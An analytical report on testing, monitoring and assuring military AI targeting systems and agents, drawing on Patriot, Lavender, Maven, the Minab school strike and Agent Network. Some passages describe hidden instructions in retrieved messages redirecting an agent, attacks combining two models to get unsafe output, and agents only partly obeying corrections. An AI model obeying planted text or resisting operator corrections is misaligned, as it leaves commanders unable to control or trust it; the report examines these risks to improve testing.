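Armed forces keep careful records of whether strikes hit their targets, but these records do not measure whether a targeting tool nominated the right ones. Suppose a tool nominates 100 buildings, 90 of which are military, and weapons destroy 95 percent of the buildings they are aimed at. The strike log will list about 95 successes, including nine or ten buildings that were not military. If developers then retrain the tool using "destroyed" as the label for a correct nomination, it will learn to nominate similar non-military buildings.

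*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN report by Cohen, describes three stages of American battle damage assessment. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence in the third. Only this last stage is designed to gather evidence that could show whether the building was what planners thought it was.

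The evidence also has to be independent of the original identification. Ammunition exploding after a strike on a supposed depot is good confirmation, and so are documents that troops later capture there. Rereading the file that put the building on the target list adds almost nothing. A unit seldom learns how many real targets its reviewers rejected, because nobody strikes or visits the rejected buildings.

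### Retests and rollback

Alarms alert a unit that something may have changed. Many changes are known in advance, so a programme can decide beforehand which ones require a retest. For the drone tool, the list might look like this:

| Change | Why old results may not apply | Check before further use |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model or new alert threshold | Errors may have moved to other conditions | All old tests, with both versions on the same images |
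| New camera or data supplier | The model receives different inputs | Paired flights with the old and new source |
| New region or season | Conditions may lie outside the defined use | Trials in the new conditions |
| Less experienced analysts or longer watches | People may accept more wrong boxes | A new trial with operators |
| Output feeds a new decision | The old minimum score may be too low | A new defined use with its own minimum |
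| New enemy paint or decoys | The opponent has changed the task | Tests against the new tactic |

Only the first row necessarily involves a change to the software, so retesting only when a vendor announces an update could miss the other cases. An AI agent that keeps memories can change without an update.

If a new version does badly, the unit needs to be able to roll back to the last approved configuration, including the old threshold and display software as well as the model. Crews should practise rollback before they need it. It is safer to run the new version in the background for a few weeks before relying on it, with its boxes hidden from the analyst, and compare its output with the old version's. Rollback doesn't help when performance drops because operating conditions have changed. If snow has fallen, for example, both versions will fail, and the unit should stop using the tool until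 the snow melts or testers approve a version for use in snow.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its software used rules that engineers had written, not a trained model, to classify radar tracks by features such as speed and flight path. The accidents are therefore not evidence of how trained models fail, but they show what can happen when an automated classifier operates in conditions that don't match its design.

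On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its two crew. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The battery sent an electronic request for the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its operators couldn't see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had stressed reacting quickly and trusting the system rather than spotting false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have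 reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A day or so later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot, which published a summary of its findings in 2005, judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, which involved nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. If each flight counts as one chance for a mistake, two shoot-downs give a rate of about one in 20,000. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating a lower rate would have taken some 60,000 flights past the batteries without an accident. The actual number of chances was much larger, since about 60 batteries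 could each detect many of the flights.

The task force also noted that electronic identification had performed badly in many training exercises and that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, later wrote that earlier tests had also exposed classification errors, which neither developers nor users dealt with adequately. If he is right, the failure was in the response to the test results rather than in the testing.

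The first remedy in the field may have contributed to the second shoot-down. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in his book on autonomous weapons that Patriot units responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping their launchers on standby. On 2 April, a false track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared, and a commander ordered launchers to "ready". Because the battery was in automatic mode, this let it fire. Although the change was to procedure and not to software, rehearsing the new procedure with a false missile track might have revealed the danger.

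The task force recommended giving operators more control, supported by new displays, software and training. The Army later fielded software intended to better distinguish between aircraft, drones and different types of missile.

### Lavender and the 90 percent sample

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak marked up to 37,000 of them as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred selections by hand and found about 90 percent correct. The army then authorised wide use of the system. From then on, the officers said, staff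 treated a Lavender selection almost as an order, and often spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The army denied this. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the tool was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its analysts had to examine each target independently. No outside body has published the sample or the system's records, so no one has independently checked either account.

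If the officers' account is right, a random sample was a sound way to estimate what share of the list was correct. If 270 out of 300 were correct, for instance, the true share would probably lie between 86 and 93 percent. On a list of 37,000, that would mean about 2,600 to 5,200 people wrongly marked, so the sample was large enough to show that there would be thousands of errors.

The sample check could establish much less about the use that followed. The officers said that the size of the list depended on the threshold commanders set. A lower threshold brings in weaker cases, so a sample taken at one setting doesn't give the accuracy at another. The staff who checked the sample could also only compare Lavender's selections with other intelligence. If both relied on the same phone records, a phone that had passed to a cousin would cause the same error in both. Membership of an armed group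 also doesn't settle whether a particular strike is lawful, or whether the person is at home when the bomb lands.

Checking that the target was a man would have caught few mistakes. If one in ten of the people wrongly selected was a woman, the check would have raised accuracy from 90 to about 91 percent. Analysts could reasonably start an inquiry from a list that is 90 percent right, but using it to kill people without further inquiry is indefensible.

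The officers also said that the army had previously assessed the damage after each strike but that, to save time, it dropped this step for junior militants marked by AI. If so, nobody could have learned from the strikes whether the 90 percent figure still held.

### Maven's growth from image recognition to target lists

Project Maven started with a task much like the drone tool's. A week after combat trials began, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But a Lawfare review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project reports that special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and that its detections were wrong more than half the time. During one live raid, though, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners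 had missed.

The two figures may be compatible, because the first could describe recall and the second precision.

The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that Maven's later score of 60 percent was for recognising tanks, and that it fell to 30 percent in snow. Very few other public figures show how Maven's accuracy varies by condition. No published figure seems to cover Iranian cities or bases, or the versions in use in 2026.

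By then image recognition was only one part of Maven. In 2018 its algorithms were already analysing text, photographs and security camera feeds as well as drone video. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and technology companies then developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Palantir, a software company, makes the platform, which combines more than 150 data inputs. Every US combatant command now uses it, Manson told Tech Policy Press.

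The American version also contains a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). While the military planned its attack on Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Its AI tools also evaluated strikes afterwards. Each of these is a separate use under the 2020 principle. A score for recognising tanks does not show how well the system ranks targets, and rankings are harder to test because experts may disagree about the right order. When the same platform suggests a target and assesses the strike, both steps may draw on the same faulty record, in which case the assessment can confirm the mistake.

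Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The United States had been listing targets in Iran for decades, and planners added hundreds more in the weeks before the war, so AI may mostly have sorted, ranked and matched existing entries rather than discovered 1,000 new targets in a day.

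The figures show that Maven worked quickly and on a large scale, but not how many of the targets were right. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI reduces processes that took hours or days to seconds. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the average is one target every 86 seconds. Reviewers worked in parallel and had vetted many targets earlier, so this is not the time each target received, but it suggests there was little time to recheck old files.

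Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing a system once and deploying it forever is obsolete for generative models, because they do many tasks and change constantly. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those rates probably don't apply to Maven, because it supplies its model with files to work from and the models have since changed. That rather supports their argument, because only a test of the current configuration on its actual task would give the relevant rate, and the Department has published no such test.

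### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Pentagon began investigating in March but did not appear to have released a report by early December. Most of what is known about the investigation's findings comes from anonymous officials.

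Those accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images examined by The Washington Post show that it had been walled off since 2015, and Google Earth images from as early as 2017 show an outdoor play area. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency coding that reached Central Command still labelled the building a military target. Central Command then created the strike coordinates from outdated information, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore of CNN. At least one analyst had noticed changes to the site by 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

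The mistake was therefore already in the data when the site went into Maven, which listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. There is no public finding that an AI model misread a picture of the school or mislabelled it. In March, officials thought an AI error was unlikely, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT says that the US accidentally struck girls' school in Iran*. A former senior defence official also warned The Washington Post against concluding too quickly that Maven or generative AI was involved.

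Officials involved in the investigation later made a narrower claim about AI, telling the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because software can work as its contract specifies while its users depend on a check that it doesn't perform.

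A written defined use should prevent this kind of misunderstanding. The drone tool's table includes the warning that an absence of boxes is no evidence that an area is empty. The equivalent statement for Maven would have been that an absence of warnings is no evidence that a target file is current. It is not public whether such a statement existed or whether the staff had read it.

Cohen reported that senior commanders bypassed database notices warning that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, and two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Monitoring failed at its last step because commanders under time pressure could override the warnings. A stronger rule would remove any target with an expired review from the list until a named person had looked at recent imagery.

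Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm might have provided another check. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The missiles evidently went where planners sent them, so the strike would count as a success on a measure of weapon accuracy. The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was present and had failed to verify it adequately, The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reported. That differs from the American officials' account of an old base entry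 that nobody corrected, though both could have contributed. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and the US government rejected its report.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody can judge its reliability without knowing how many anomalies it missed. Testers could plant known stale records among genuine ones. If they planted 59 and the function flagged them all, that would support a detection rate of at least 95 percent for stale records of that kind. They would also have to check whether reviewers now look less carefully at unflagged files, which could recreate the original problem.

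Recent policy makes such tests more urgent. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, which now envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Several targeting experts hope more automation could help, for example by comparing target files with public maps. That hope seems reasonable for a building with a play area visible on Google Earth.

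### How errors come to light

Investigating a single accident can show the steps that led to it and prove that a particular kind of failure can happen. Calculating the rate of such failures also requires the number of times the system was used and a reliable count of its other mistakes. Counting the school in Minab as the only mistake in 13,000 strikes would give a very low error rate, but that rate would be correct only if investigators had found every mistake.

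Patriot comes closest to having a usable rate, because an air force always notices when one of its own aircraft fails to return. The count still omits friendly aircraft that the software misclassified but nobody fired on. When the victims are on the other side, the attacker may never learn of a mistake or may have reasons not to look. Minab drew attention because many children died and because videos and commercial satellite images let outsiders check official statements. A missile strike that destroyed an empty warehouse based on an equally old file would probably have counted as a success.

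Secrecy further limits the evidence. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss a war in which key details about the use of AI remain largely hidden. Cohen reported that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of damage assessment for Minab, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace that stage. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Leaks can also favour successes, such as the person in the bushes, over failures, such as the month of useless boxes, because successes make better stories.

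A random audit would avoid much of this selection. Reviewers outside the chain of command could pick 300 of the 13,000 strikes at random and investigate each one fully. If they found three wrong targets, that would put the error rate between about 0.2 and 2.9 percent, or very roughly 30 to 380 strikes. The military could publish that range without naming any targets.

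## Reviews of test methods: which assumptions fail for AI agents

An official may have laboratory scores, flight logs, results from a trial with operators and a plan for audits in service, but must still decide whether together they justify using the system. Engineers set out that reasoning in an assurance case, where they explain why evidence from a test supports a claim about the system in service.

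The argument is easy to leave out because a large file of test reports looks complete without it. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak link for AI agents.

### A short assurance case for the drone tool

The main claim for the drone-camera tool could be that trained analysts can rely on one exact version of it to guide where they look over farmland in daylight. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the case splits it into smaller ones. The evidence below is invented.

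| Claim | Evidence | Argument | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool finds at least 95 percent of vehicles | 59 independent flights past a vehicle, with no misses | The flights had the unit's own mix of weather and altitude, and the version is the one in service | The unit starts flying mostly in haze |
| Analysts reject most wrong boxes | A trial in which ordinary analysts rejected 80 percent of them | The trial had the same watch length and alert rate as the unit | Watches get longer |
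| The display hides all boxes outside the approved area and altitudes | 300 simulated boundary crossings, all handled correctly | The check uses a map and an altimeter, and does not depend on the model | The map is out of date |
| The unit would soon notice a decline | A daily audit of 100 boxes, which sounds an alarm about two days after errors double | The second analyst can't see the first one's decisions | Haze misleads both analysts in the same way |

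A sceptic can challenge any row. In the first row, for example, the army's own drivers may have parked the vehicles in the open, while an enemy would park under trees. The programme then has to fly more trials or narrow the claim. The main practical benefit of an assurance case is that it shows which missing fact would change the decision. But the people who write the case usually want approval, and a fluent argument can hide weak evidence, so somebody outside the programme should look for flaws in it.

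The argument for the drone tool consists mostly of comparing test conditions with conditions in service. That comparison is harder for an agent, which may choose its own information, keep memories and pass work to other agents.

### The review of 240 test practices

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted an activity as a practice if the document described what to examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They sorted the practices by life-cycle stage (tests of components, tests of the integrated system, and monitoring in service) and by eight dimensions of evaluation. The dimensions were functional performance, non-functional performance such as speed and cost, robustness, stability of behaviour, differences between conditions or groups, security, safety, and human-machine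 teaming.

The researchers then identified each method's assumptions about the system under test and kept only the eight that a document stated or directly implied. They used a dozen interviews with specialists, whom they found through personal contacts, to help interpret the documents.

The review included no tests of agents. It argues that when agents have a property that conflicts with a test method's assumptions, the method's results are less informative about them. This reasoning can show testers where to look for problems, but not how often they occur. Public documents also omit classified programmes and much of what experienced range staff do informally, so a gap in the documents may not be a gap in practice.

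### Behaviour, inputs and connections

Testers can't test every case, so they group cases that should produce the same kind of behaviour and test one from each group. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that moves army units between tasks. It proposes transferring a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes reassigning the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester might put these proposals in the same group because both reassign a unit, and then test only the harmless one.

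A tester who had thought of this case could split the group. But whether a move is harmful depends on what else is happening and on the moves before it. An agent with 330 possible moves has about 109,000 possible sequences of two moves and 36 million of three.

An agent's inputs are also harder to list in advance because it looks for information itself, whereas testers largely control what the drone tool sees by choosing where to fly. In a naval scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of ships and decides which radars, aircraft and submarines to query about gaps. If testers jam one radar in half of the runs and the agent responds by querying an allied ship, any difference in results between the two sets of runs combines the effect of the jamming with the effect of the new source.

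According to Richard and colleagues, this makes it harder to trace results to their causes. This problem matters less when testers assign the jamming at random, because a commander would experience the combined effect. But the result will hold in service only if an allied ship is there to answer.

A language model can also follow retrieved text as if it were an instruction. An intercepted message containing the words "treat all earlier reports as false" could pass every check on format and length and still change what the agent does next.

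Integration testing assumes a fixed list of the databases, services and tools that a system connects to. In a coalition scenario, each country has its own agent, and a coordinating agent combines their summaries. When another country joins, its agent brings different rules of engagement and secrecy, and the tested list is out of date. The new connection also changes who exchanges information with whom, even though no national authority decided on that change. This assumption may be the easiest of the eight to restore, since administrators can refuse a new connection until testers have tried it, but doing so gives up some of the flexibility that made the agents attractive.

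### Repetition, memory and purpose

Repeated trials are most informative when they are independent draws from the same stable process. In a planning scenario, two staffs give the same agent the same problem and get different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake. Small early differences can grow, much as errors compound over a long task.

Testers can still get valid statistics when an agent's behavior varies, by counting successes over whole tasks. But they have to restore the agent's memory to the same starting point before each task, whereas in service the memory carries over from one task to the next.

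Memory also makes test results go out of date without any visible change. In the naval scenario, each new watch officer inherits sensor reports and the agent's inferences from earlier reports, with nothing to mark which is which. After a month, the agent may hold thousands of inferences that testers never saw. Most rules require a retest only after a declared change, such as new software, so the growth in memory would not trigger one. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid, but the agent could no longer maintain a picture of the situation from one watch to the next, which is a large part of its job.

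A test also needs a fixed objective against which to judge behaviour, but agents break an order into smaller goals and revise them as they go. Suppose an agent coordinating several headquarters moves fuel from one brigade to another. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence, or it may have misread what the commander wanted, and the instruction to move the fuel looks the same in both cases. Testers can partly separate the two by holding the intelligence constant, so that new intelligence can't explain a change in priorities, but nobody can do that during a campaign.

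### Teams of agents and their supervisors

Engineers usually test the parts of a system first and then concentrate on the connections between them. This saves work if each part behaves the same in the assembled system as it did alone. In the planning scenario, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. The supply plan could have a brigade crossing a river on Tuesday while the strike plan has it crossing on Thursday, even if each plan is sound by itself. No test of a single agent would find this fault. Staff officers might once have caught it while talking to each other, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

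Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 percent of the time by attacking either model alone. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the 43 percent figure doesn't predict how often an ordinary team of agents would fail.

Testing the whole team is also difficult. According to another paper they cite, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs, so someone testing such a design could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

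The remaining assumption is that a person can supervise the system, which requires understanding what it is doing and having the authority and time to intervene. The agent that reassigns army units makes proposals at its own pace, so the officer has the least time for each one when the battle is busiest. The officer's approval rate is hard to interpret because it rises when the agent improves or when the officer stops reading the proposals. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Planting some bad proposals, like the false boxes in a trial of the drone tool, would help distinguish these causes.

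The paper does not assess how to restore this assumption. That would take experiments with people and a stable measure of the agent's performance, to judge whether people trust it too much. The omission is reasonable for one paper, but it leaves a large gap because official statements about military agents rely heavily on human supervision. The experiments with cadets and battle managers fill little of this gap, since they covered single pieces of advice or short tasks.

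Several of these assumptions were doubtful long before AI agents. In 2003, for example, Patriot crews could not supervise their system well. Persistent memory and self-chosen inputs are more distinctive of agents, because with them normal operation can make a system behave differently than it did in testing.

### Narrower claims that testers might support

Testers cannot yet support a claim as broad as "this agent is safe for military planning". Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that they think testers could support if test methods mature. We can illustrate the main ones with the agent from the beginning of this report, which steers a drone and searches old imagery to find an armoured battalion.

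The first step is to limit the mission. For example, the agent might have approval to search two named districts with one drone and three image archives, and to draft a report for an officer to read. Developers of driverless cars similarly define operating conditions and then sample test scenarios from them. But road types and weather are easier to list than an enemy's choices, so a definition of a military mission will have larger gaps.

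Testers should also judge the whole sequence of actions. Suppose the agent correctly reports that the battalion is in a certain wood. A test that grades only the report would pass the agent even if it had relied on last week's image and the battalion simply hadn't moved. Testers would catch the mistake by checking the record of the agent's actions against a rule, such as one requiring it to open an image less than six hours old before it reports a position. Such rules still work when the agent words its report differently in every run.

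Judging whether a search plan was sensible is harder and needs an expert or an AI judge. AI judges are cheap, but their verdicts can change when testers reword the scoring guide without altering its meaning. In one experiment, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised false positives by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use AI judges to explore and sort results, but not to certify a system.

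A separate program can enforce some limits while the agent is running by checking each action before it takes effect, much like run-time assurance in aircraft. If the agent tries to send the drone outside the two districts without an officer's approval, the program blocks the command. Such checks cover the limits of a mission but very little of how well the agent carries it out.

Another claim is that testers know how much the agent's results normally vary. They run the same task many times with the same version, tools and starting memory. Suppose the agent finds the battalion in 80 of 100 runs before service, and a copy with a month of memories finds it in 70 of 100. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Testers would need nearly 300 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop from 80 to 70 percent.

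One way to make such comparisons is to keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, including its starting memory. Testers replay a sample of live inputs through the copy and compare its behaviour with that of the agent in service. The replay is imperfect because the copy may request an image that the live agent never requested and nobody recorded.

Testers also need to check how agents handle corrections. If an officer tells an agent that a bridge is down, the outdated information may remain in a summary, a half-finished plan or another agent's memory. Testers could give the agent false information, correct it, and measure how long the error continues to affect the agent's actions. For a team of agents, they could alter a grid reference in one agent's message and track it through the other agents. Many of these methods come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them for command and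 control.

### Expiry dates and named owners

Some of the evidence can come only from service, so Richard and colleagues treat approval as a decision that an official has to keep renewing. Each piece of evidence has expiry conditions, and a specific person is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the battalion-finding agent, test results might expire after 90 days, after 500 tasks, when anyone adds a data source, or when the replay shows a change larger than the normal variation.

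Those numbers are invented, and the review gives no real ones. It lists the size of change that should trigger a retest or withdrawal among the main unsolved problems. Any fixed date is partly a guess, but it is easy to apply and catches slow changes that don't set off any other trigger. In a related arrangement, American medical regulators give a manufacturer advance approval for a limited range of changes to a device.

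Expiry conditions don't work if people under pressure can ignore them. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed notices that target intelligence was badly out of date. When the evidence supporting an agent's approval expires, the agent should therefore lose access to its tools automatically until its owner renews the approval. The owner must also have the authority to leave it switched off. A named owner may accept less uncertainty because they will have to answer for accepting it, although naming them doesn't reduce the uncertainty itself.

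### Agent Network

The Department of War launched a large project of this kind, Agent Network, in June 2026. According to the Department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the project's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, and three regional commands are partners. The Department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

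The announcement names battle management, decision support and targeting as the areas that Agent Network will transform. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first use cases concern military decision-making and "predictive targeting". These labels are too broad to serve as defined uses, because a tester can't work out from them which sources the agents may search, what counts as a good option or when the agents should give none. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) adds that the project aims to embed agents in command systems such as Maven, so the agents' options may rest on the same target files that proved out of date at Minab.

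The published description is still detailed enough to show where an assurance case would need support.

| What the Department has announced | Assumption at risk | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems | Testers can specify the inputs | Results when testers plant false reports and hidden instructions in those systems |
| Agents work together on a common network | Connections stay fixed, and tested parts behave the same together | Tests of the whole team, repeated when an agent joins or changes |
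| Options reach commanders within seconds | A person can supervise | The share of planted bad options that commanders reject |
| Testing continues during fielding | Old evidence stays valid | Results for each configuration, with expiry conditions |

The Department also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Engineers could verify the part about strikes by showing that no agent is connected to a weapon. The meaning of "select" is less clear. If agents scan 200 possible targets and show a commander three, the commander makes the final choice, but the agents have already excluded 197. Testers would need to examine a sample of the excluded targets as well as the three shown.

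By early December 2026, the Department did not appear to have published any test results, pass marks or failure rates for Agent Network, though classified results may exist. In May, before the launch, the Department's AI chief gave Congress no test data on the project. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Written Statement for the Record* that for AI-enabled warfare in Iran, "the question now is not whether it works" but how to scale it up. In November the office that runs Agent Network became the Super Intelligence Office, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its existing programmes will continue.

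Testing at scale would be difficult even with good methods. Stanley reported that the Department had already deployed more than 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil. If each had to complete 59 tasks without a failure, testers would have to grade about 3.5 million tasks. At ten minutes a task, this would take one person roughly 300 years of work. Many of these agents, such as one that looks up passages in the US legal code, probably need little testing. Others give guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a wrong answer could have serious consequences. So the Department first needs a list of its agents, sorted by what their mistakes could cause.

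Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports that an anonymous intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme said tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and thought that governing them all would be nearly impossible. This is one person's opinion.

Army Cyber Command has described a more gradual approach. It started in April 2026 with agents for a few roles and has since mapped out agents for an entire cyber protection team. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says that people check the agents' work daily, retrain them if necessary and decide which tasks they can do alone. As of October, a person was still in the loop for all of the work. This approach is close to the continuing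 approval that Richard and colleagues recommend. Its main risk is that retraining changes the agent, so its earlier good record may no longer apply.

### Testing how an agent interprets orders

An agent can perform every step competently and still pursue something the commander didn't ask for. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a test for this that buyers would run before deployment:

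1. A panel of military operators writes typical orders in ordinary language, including orders to abort, and records exactly what each one means.
2. A red team prepares misleading surroundings for each order, such as false intelligence reports, faked sensor data or hidden instructions in a document.
3. The agent receives every order in both normal and misleading surroundings.
4. Evaluators infer its interpretation from what it does and, where available, from its written reasoning, then compare this with the recorded meaning.

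The result is the Interpretive Alignment Score:

IAS = 1 − (1/N) × Σ d(intended meaningᵢ, actual interpretationᵢ)

where N is the number of test instructions and d is the distance between the two meanings, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. A perfect score is 1.

The test depends on d, which Sahoo does not define. A standard measure of text similarity would be a poor choice. "Hold fire until 0600" and "hold fire until 0800" are almost identical as texts, but confusing them could kill people. "Stay out of the town" and "do not enter the built-up area" share few words but require nearly the same behaviour. A safer approach would be for the panel to list observable consequences for each order, such as whether the drone crossed the edge of the town, and score those.

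An average score can also hide complete failure on one kind of order. Suppose that five of 100 test orders are orders to abort, and that the agent misreads all five completely but understands the other 95. It scores 0.95, the same score the drones have at the start of Sahoo's illustrative mission, when everything is normal. A buyer should therefore set a separate minimum for each kind of order. Separate scores for normal and misleading surroundings would also show how much of the misunderstanding an enemy could cause.

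In Sahoo's plan, the procurement agency designs and runs the test and sets the minimum score, and national regulators audit whether the test was hard enough. The agency knows what the AI agent is for, but may be under pressure to field the agent quickly. An independent test office would be a better choice to set the minimum score, although the American one has lost much of its staff.

The score also doesn't measure whether an agent obeys a correction it has understood. Sahoo proposes a second measure, the Correction Impact Ratio, which divides the change in behaviour after a correction by the change the operator intended. In the illustrative mission, a commander tells surveillance drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time off the target, for a ratio of 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.6 for moderate corrections and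 0.9 for large ones, such as aborting a mission. For an abort, 0.9 seems too low, because ten drones could reach it if nine returned to base and one continued the attack.

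## Attempts to confine a general-purpose model to a defined use

The drone-camera tool can only draw boxes, so testing how well it draws them covers everything it does. But a language model that passes a test on one task will still attempt thousands of others if asked.

The test supports the claim that, in configuration c, doing task t under conditions k, the model succeeds in at least a share R of attempts. A user who asks for a different task changes t but not c. The claim then no longer applies to what the model is doing, but the version number stays the same and no software update triggers a retest. Untested requests make the overall success rate uncertain in the same way as unfamiliar inputs do. With R at 99 percent and 30 percent of requests untested, the overall rate could be anywhere from 69.3 to 99.3 percent. The untested share depends mostly on the weather and the enemy for the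 drone tool, but for a language model it also depends on the users, who may not know which tasks have been tested.

### One model, two jobs

Suppose a brigade workshop uses a language model to summarise vehicle maintenance logs. Testers gave it 299 logs, each with a serious fault, and every summary mentioned the fault, which supports a claim of 99 percent reliability. A planner in the same headquarters then pastes 40 files on enemy depots and command posts into the same model and asks it to rank them as targets.

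| Evidence for the maintenance summaries | Does it cover ranking targets? | What testers still need |
|---|---|---|
| The network protects data up to a stated level of secrecy | Yes, unless the target files are more secret | A check of the files' classification |
| The unit can identify the model version and roll it back | Yes | Nothing |
| The model answers within ten seconds at busy times | Mostly | A run with longer files |
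| Hidden instructions in a log did not change the summary | Partly, because an enemy has more reason to tamper with reports on targets | Attacks planted in such reports |
| 299 logs with no missed fault | No | Rankings of past or invented cases, compared with those of several experts |
| Mechanics caught most bad summaries | No, because a mechanic can go and look at the vehicle | A trial with planners that includes some bad rankings |
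| Missed faults come to light at the next inspection | No, because a bad ranking may never come to light | Audits of a random sample of rankings |

The minimum score for finding vehicle faults isn't suitable for identifying targets either. Missing one serious fault in 100 may be tolerable if every vehicle also gets a monthly inspection, but including one school in every 100 targets would not be.

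A unit is more likely to widen a model's use in small steps than to jump straight from one task to the other. For example, the workshop might ask for summaries in January and for advice on which vehicles to repair first in March. In April the operations staff ask which vehicles will be ready for a raid. In June somebody gives the model captured enemy logs to estimate how many enemy tanks still run, and by August it is suggesting which repair depot to bomb. A reviewer who compared each request with the original written use would reject the one in March, but might approve them all if they compared each only with the previous one.

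### Approving one use at a time

The most direct remedy is for an official to approve each job separately, with a table like the drone tool's for each, as the former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency proposed. A good score on logs then can't serve as evidence for target ranking, and somebody is responsible for each use. But written approval doesn't prevent a planner from typing a question about an unapproved job. The approved use can also widen if its label is too loose, such as "staff support", which would cover both jobs in the example.

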